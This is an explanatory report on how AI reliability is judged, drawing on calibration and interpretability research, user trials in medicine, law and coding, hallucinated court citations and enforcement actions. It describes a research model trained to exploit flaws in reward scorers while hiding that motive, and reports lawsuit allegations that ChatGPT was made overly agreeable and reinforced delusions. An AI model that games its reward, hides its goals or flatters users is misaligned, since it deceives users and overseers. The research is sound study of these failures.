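Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers kept an answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A company that sends answers above 80% straight to customers and the rest to its staff would route those answers differently if it reworded its prompt.

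Hidden instructions can also change how confident a model sounds. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three older models to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The models stated higher confidence when answering as an expert, but their accuracy was about the same. A system prompt that calls an assistant a leading tax specialist may therefore make it sound surer without making it more accurate. Readers tend to rely more on answers that sound sure.

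Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking the model to estimate its accuracy separately from answering. They showed it ten questions, asked how many it could answer correctly, and collected the answers in another prompt. On expert-level physics questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.21. The method gives one estimate for all ten questions, so it helps less with deciding which answers to check.

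Errors in the answer key can distort all such results, because a correct answer that the key marks as wrong looks the same as an overconfident mistake. DeepSeek appeared to be right 86% of the time until Meyer, Rossi and colleagues checked the answers by hand and corrected the figure to 90.9%.

### Whether models can report their internal states

Models can give useful confidence estimates, which suggests that they have some information about their own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that represent "can't answer the question" are active by default. If the question concerns a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of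 him. When they artificially activated the features that represent a known answer, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

The model's "I don't know" response depends on an internal state that is related to what information it has, but also partly to familiarity. A familiar name can suppress this default response even if the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. This may be why models often make up details about obscure people and ideas whose names appear in their training data.

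In a broader study, Mayne and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own decisions with explanations by other models that had made the same decisions. A model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack.

That conclusion goes a little further than the result supports. The same weights produce a model's explanation and its next decision, so both may reflect the same associations without the model detecting any internal state. The addition example also shows that a model can be unable to detect how it performs even a simple skill it uses constantly. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models do no better at recognising their general tendencies. A user can reasonably treat a model's report about itself as a clue, but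 needs to check it against what the model does.

### What a look inside can add to a decision

Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal activity, can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same text. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the answer or first identified the state as Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento, which showed that it was using the intermediate step. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

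The tools can also reveal parts of a model's character that its own account hides. The researchers studied a model that colleagues had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to keep this motive secret. Features related to those flaws were active in all 100 short conversations they tried. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. A buyer who had only asked the model about its goals would not have learned any of this. Finding an unsuspected goal would be harder, though, because the researchers knew what had gone into this model's training.

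The tools leave most of a model unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of the computation. Anthropic reported that understanding how a model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Failing to find a calculation doesn't prove that the model didn't do it, and finding no problem on one prompt doesn't show that the model can be trusted on others.

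A diagram of a mechanism can also be convincing and wrong. It describes the replacement model, and some of its connections may not exist in the original. People also label the features and decide which to group together. The researchers therefore treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. The method guarantees that some of these tests will agree with the diagram, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final output. An interpretability result without such a test is weak support for a claim about a product.

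Most buyers can't run these tests, since they need a model's weights and most leading developers keep theirs private. Even the full reasoning text is often unavailable. Davies and Bearman explain that rivals could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers set some precedent in early 2026 by giving METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for a risk assessment. A buyer can ask whether an outside evaluator has had similar access to the product's model, and whether the evaluator examined the version now on sale.

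## Studies of people using AI products for real work

A patient or lawyer who uses an AI product has to decide what to ask, describe the problem in her own words and act on the reply. Tests of models leave most of this out, and the experiments on readers usually supplied the questions. Researchers have also studied people using these products on realistic tasks, mainly in medicine, law and programming.

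### Patients asking for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

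The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
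|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | significantly more often than people using the models | about as often as people using the models |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded (odds of 1 to 2), about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the best response, which is the decision that matters most to a patient.

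When given the full scenario, the models suggested a relevant condition more than 90% of the time, but in conversation with participants they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. Participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

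Participants also struggled to choose among the suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking at random from the model's list. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a much better check, holding back some information and then testing the model's suggestions against it.

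Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the medical conditions in a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. A company that tests a health assistant on simulated users may therefore overestimate it and misjudge which scenarios real users will find difficult.

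The data come from 2024, and all three models are obsolete. A current product that asks more questions before answering might get much of the information that participants left out, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will lead to better results for users. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache knows more about it, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

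### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors should be better than patients at noticing a bad suggestion from an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

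Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group voluntarily consulted ChatGPT.

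The trial shows that wrong advice caused worse diagnoses. Because every participant had access to ChatGPT, it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

Other studies disagree about how much experience protects doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, laypeople's overall accuracy improves as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / 34), though a missed cancer may do more harm than a correct diagnosis does good.

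Primary care physicians in the same study remained about as accurate when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. The order in which a product presents information may therefore matter as much as the user's training.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists were less accurate when given wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

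The suggestions in that experiment were ratings on a standard scale, so doctors can over-rely on a machine even when it offers no persuasive argument. The review suggests that fluent language could make the problem worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

### Separating over-reliance from ordinary mistakes

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same wrong conclusion unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant followed the conversation. In some consultations the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions, and in the others the assistant only recorded them.

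When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points, and with so few consultations, even that difference could be due to chance. Counting every match as over-reliance would have given a rate of 55.8%, about three times as high.

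Overall, doctors who used the assistant included the correct diagnosis among their three guesses 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for doctors without it. The comparison favours the assistant, because the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up and the researchers had chosen difficult cases. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the product.

One trial found a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different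 families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. But only the traffic light, which varied from case to case, could indicate which recommendations to doubt. Its value depends on whether the other models detect the error. Errors that researchers insert may be easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes, which other models may share.

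### Legal research tools

Several companies sell legal research products that search a database of real cases and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In principle, this should stop the model from inventing cases. In *Hallucination Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools of this kind, which vendors had sold as reliable. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

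If every answer carried the same independent risk of hallucination, a lawyer who asked five questions would get at least one hallucination 61% of the time at the lower rate (1 − 0.83⁵) and 86% of the time at the higher one (1 − 0.67⁵). In practice, errors probably cluster in certain kinds of questions, so some lawyers would see few errors and others many.

Retrieval gives the model real documents, but the model still writes the answer and can misstate what a case decided. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss that error. The link to a real case may also make the answer look better supported than an ordinary chatbot's.

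Magesh and colleagues' error rates apply to the tools as they were when tested, and vendors may have improved them since. The rates also don't measure how often errors cause harm, because lawyers may catch many of them first.

### Court decisions about invented material

Some of the errors that lawyers miss end up in court. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions from around the world about such material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company blog Vaquill (2026).

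Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025, so it had tripled in under ten months. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Invented citations are the most common problem, but Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found many false quotations and misrepresented precedents.

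Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore counts detected cases, and it can't provide an error rate. The number of cases depends on three other quantities:

cases listed = filings prepared with AI × share containing hallucinated material × share of those that a court identifies and Charlotin lists

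The database supplies only the number on the left, and very different values on the right would fit it. If people prepared a million filings with AI, 1% contained hallucinated material, and 22% of those reached the database, it would hold 2,200 cases. It would also hold 2,200 if people prepared ten million filings with AI, 2% contained hallucinated material, and 1.1% of those reached the database.

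For the same reason, the growth in cases doesn't show that AI tools are getting worse, and it could continue even while they improve. More people are using the tools. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases.

Invented citations probably also make up a larger share of the database than of the actual problem, because they are the easiest to catch. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but to catch a misrepresentation they have to read the case. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas court issued a warning without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's checking software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

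Counts from different sources may not be comparable. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but that total includes suspected ones. The entries can also contain mistakes. Stanford CIS (2025) selected 117 American cases from Charlotin's database that supposedly involved lawyers and their staff, then removed one duplicate and two cases that involved people representing themselves.

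The database is still strong evidence that people rely too much on AI, often missing errors that a quick search would have exposed. In the database's decisions from January 2026, many courts gave only a warning, but others imposed fines, dismissed a claim or referred a lawyer to the bar. An Israeli court denied legal costs to a party that had won its case.

In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that doesn't exist. The court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, an established commercial service, and declined to impose sanctions because nobody had acted recklessly or in bad faith. Lawyers still need to check citations from a well-known supplier, even though relying on one may protect them from punishment.

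### How much time programmers think they save

A lawyer may learn from the court that a citation was false, but programmers who misjudge how much time AI saves them may never find out. In a trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues compared developers' estimates with measured times (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated the effect as

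S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to these times:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
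| Measured | 119 |

Developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had made their work take 19% longer. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction they believed in.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Judging the effect of AI is harder, because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

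Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

The slowdown may be specific to this kind of work. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues say their results don't rule out large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

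### Newer coding tools

The result no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest.

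METR suspects that its trial underestimated the time AI saves because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has one task on which AI saves 10% of the time and another on which it saves 80%. If she submits only the first, the trial will record a saving of 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

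With trials harder to run, researchers may have to rely more on what users report. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have done. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but gains little value if her project didn't need a dashboard.

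Even the lower figures are open to doubt. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

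Records of what people did with AI are another source of evidence. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit because they cover only tasks done with the tool. If someone does half of her work ten times as fast with AI and the rest at her usual speed, 100 hours of work takes 55 hours, so she is only 1.8 times as fast overall.

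If a manager had asked developers in early 2025 whether a coding tool saved time, they could have been wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. Developers using current tools are more likely to get that right, but their estimates of the size of the effect are still doubtful.

### What each kind of study can establish

These studies answer different questions, and none gives a general rate of over-reliance.

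| Design | What it can establish | Why it gives no general rate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether access to AI, or an error in its advice, caused a change in results | Researchers choose the people and tasks, and sometimes the errors. |
| Test of a tool | How often the tool is wrong on a set of questions | Nobody has to act on the answers. |
| Register of court decisions | That a problem exists, how people discover it and what follows | It omits undetected errors and AI use that caused no problem. |
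| Survey of users | What users believe about the product | Their beliefs may be wrong. |

A tool's error rate can be combined with the share of wrong answers people accept only if both figures come from the same people doing the same work. Multiplying the error rate of a legal research tool by the share of wrong suggestions that doctors accepted could mislead, because lawyers may check more or less carefully than doctors. People may also be most careful with the questions on which a tool is most often wrong.

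A direct estimate for law would require a random sample of court filings. Researchers would have to find out which ones were prepared with AI, then check every citation and quotation in them, including those nobody had challenged. They would also need to know which errors the lawyers had caught before filing, because the filings contain only the errors they missed.

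## Cases in which organisations misjudged or misdescribed a product

A hospital or government department seldom runs an experiment before it adopts an AI product. It usually relies on the seller's figures, or on what its own staff assume the tool will do. Complaints, official letters and news reports show how either can mislead an organisation.

### A sepsis score with no text to read

An organisation can make this kind of mistake without reading any fluent text. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, also offered them a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record and triggers an alert when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 but did not disclose the details of the model.

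Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. In records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

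Timing may explain much of the gap between the two figures. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they added scores from the first three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to about 0.80. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, which appear in the record, so an alert gives them little new information.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it, and later released a revised version. The Michigan results come from one hospital system and may not hold elsewhere. But a hospital that knew only Epic's figure couldn't tell whether the alerts would come early enough to help its own patients.

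### A detector tested on different text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that Workado lacked proper support for either claim.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built or trained the model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use.

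| | What the students trained it on | What Workado advertised it for |
|---|---|---|
| Type of text | Abstracts of research papers | Marketing copy and other everyday writing |
| Source of AI-written text | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others |

The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. The students had also published results for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written texts. Workado could have read these results, and the FTC alleges that it ran no tests of its own.

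The FTC itself has described the lower figure in two ways. In its press release on the proposed settlement, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said it "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If this figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the results for 1,000 of each would be:

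| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written texts | 532 | 468 |
| 1,000 human texts | 42 | 958 |

That makes 1,490 right answers out of 2,000, or 74.5%. The model flagged about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would flag half. On these assumptions, 93% of the flagged texts were AI-written, but so were 33% of the texts that passed. Passing was therefore weak evidence that a person had written the text.

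How far a flag can be trusted also depends on how common AI-written text is. If one essay in ten were AI-written, the same error rates would produce about 53 correct flags and 38 false ones per 1,000 essays, so 42% of the flagged essays would be the students' own work. A teacher can't calculate that percentage from a single accuracy figure, even a correct one.

The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. Workado may no longer claim that its detectors are effective unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to send its customers a letter telling them that the FTC says the company lacked proof. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* quotes the letter. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations.

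### An error rate that customers could hardly check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced a settlement with the company, saying that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time.

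No hospital could easily have tested such a claim. Suppose staff check n summaries and find no severe error. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of that happening would be

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Staff would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error before they could be 95% confident that the rate was as low as advertised. They would need far fewer checks to discover that the rate was much higher. If one summary in 1,000 had a severe error, checking 3,000 would very probably reveal at least one.

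The figure also depends on what counts as severe. A company that counts only errors likely to injure a patient will report a far lower rate than one that counts every wrong date or missing drug. Pieces had classified hallucinations by severity, and it told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the industry has no common standard for hallucinations in such summaries.

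Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement, saying the agreement concerned how the company reported hallucinations and didn't mention the safety of its products. The attorney general's press release doesn't include a measured rate to compare with the company's, so readers can't tell from it how accurate the advertised rate was.

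The agreement imposed no financial penalty and runs for five years, though Texas can end it after one. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about misuses that make errors more likely. With this information, a hospital could at least see which errors the accuracy figure leaves out.

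### Invented references in a government report

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the finished report cited academic work that doesn't exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

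In a September 2025 letter, Deloitte (2025) explained how its team had used AI. The department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, after Deloitte set out the risks and how it would reduce them. Shortly before delivering the report, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, jobs that seem merely clerical. The letter describes no similar risk assessment for these jobs.

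Completing a citation requires adding information, not just formatting it. A language model can fill a gap with a plausible but false title or page number as smoothly as with a real one. The team had supplied a full list of sources, which may have made the output seem safe.

Deloitte's staff had received training that stressed checking AI output against its sources, but their review corrected only some of the errors. An outside expert found what they had missed. Emails released by the department, DEWR, include a journalist's enquiry passing on a welfare academic's concerns about the references. The academic knew the field and so was well placed to notice. Most readers would see nothing unusual in a reference to an invented book by a real legal scholar, as judges have found with invented citations in court filings.

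Deloitte corrected the report and refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract price. In October, its chief executive apologised. Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", although the earlier letter had said that staff reviewed the output in line with their training and the firm's policies. The department said the substance of the report still stood.

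### How much of a discovery was Claude's

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic announced a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic credited Claude with finding the new system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

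Anthropic's evidence comes from records of Claude's work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how they set copies of Claude to search 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. It reports that Claude examined the DNA directly and noticed an unusual pattern of repeats next to certain enzymes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that account. His team had shared unpublished research with Claude, and he said the announced finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that the team had been studying the enzymes for four years. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying.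 He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, Hunt reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

Even if the Copenhagen team was first, Claude may have found the enzymes independently, since two groups can notice the same pattern in the same data. The session records can show that Claude remarked on the repeats, but not what it had learned in training or why people pointed it at this part of biology. Yoon and colleagues say they themselves chose the enzyme family as a test case. "High-level direction" could mean that choice alone or much closer guidance.

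Outsiders could judge this better if they saw every instruction the researchers gave, including those for searches that led nowhere. This information would also help a laboratory considering using Claude in the same way, because if experts guided much of the work, the laboratory will need its own experts to get similar results.

### Claims about ChatGPT's safety

On 14 October 2026, the US states of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts over ChatGPT's character more than its competence. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people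 to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. Some states also look beyond ChatGPT's effects on its users, asking for limits on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

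OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company had also introduced a version for teenagers in August. OpenAI acknowledged that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

In its reply, OpenAI lists safeguards but doesn't say how often they fail. The states' examples don't show this either, even if all of them are accurate, because a product with hundreds of millions of users could produce many terrible conversations at a very low rate. To prove deception, the states will also have to connect what OpenAI told the public with how the product behaved. The experiments on warmth make part of their case plausible, since training models to sound warmer made them more likely to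 endorse users' false beliefs. But they didn't test how OpenAI designed ChatGPT.

### What technology workers know about humanlike AI

People inside technology companies may have little more guidance than their customers. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) at Google Research held seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers in October and November 2023 for their paper *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*. The participants included engineers, product managers, designers, writers, publicists and policy analysts.

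Many people described pressure to adopt AI with few rules for using it. One content strategist started a new job and found colleagues had been using ChatGPT to write for the company's website with no guidelines. A designer objected to decisions based on senior staff's opinions, because her company's research had found little user demand for humanlike output. An engineer explained that written guidance could become useless as soon as the company switched to a new version of the model.

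Several participants thought that humanlike answers made errors harder to see. A content manager said that if you aren't careful, "you just run with it". Her example was an AI suggestion for a blog article on how to clean a microwave's filter. The suggestion sounds sensible, but she said such filters can only be thrown away. An engineer recalled receiving a Linux command that would have been dangerous to run.

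Participants' concerns depended on their jobs. Policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about fraud and abuse, while writers and publicists talked most about factual errors. Engineers tended to treat humanlikeness as one aspect of a model's quality. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers usually design the evaluations, so a company may never test for problems that its other staff can see. A buyer could reduce this risk by asking the people who handle complaints or fraud what a trial should include.

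The study records what people said in groups, where some may have held back or gone along with others. It is also three years old, and companies may have written policies since. Only four participants had worked on training models. Confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from following particular product decisions, so the study can't show that missing guidance caused any specific failure.

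### What US enforcement covers

The FTC now acts mainly against false statements about AI products and is wary of restricting what the products can do. The clearest sign is that in December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. The order had barred Rytr from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, because users could produce fake ones.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains the FTC's reasoning about its Rytr order. The original complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, or that it knew or should have known that customers would use the tool unlawfully. The FTC concluded that the complaint described no violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government had told the FTC to look for such orders.

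The FTC brought more than a dozen further cases about false claims in 2025, and many of the most recent concern claims made to other businesses, according to Fleischaker (2026) in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. In one case, companies claimed that an AI service could target advertisements by listening to conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists.

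Fleischaker also describes the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising but whose decisions aren't legally binding. It has criticised demonstrations that imply better performance than the product can sustain, and productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. METR's trial supports the second objection, because the developers in it thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

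On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The agency argues that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it steers answers towards some other goal without saying so. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the FTC doesn't usually regard hallucinations caused by technical limits as deception, though misstating how often they occur can be deceptive. A company can reduce its legal risk by disclosing that it steers answers towards another goal, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what people expect.

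The FTC's examples include changing answers for ideological reasons, under political pressure or to avoid liability under state laws, such as Colorado's law on discriminatory outcomes. The agency suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such changes. The same reasoning might apply to a chatbot that a company knowingly trained to please users at the expense of accuracy, though that case is not among those examples. Comments closed on 31 July, and lawyers still described the statement as a proposal in August.

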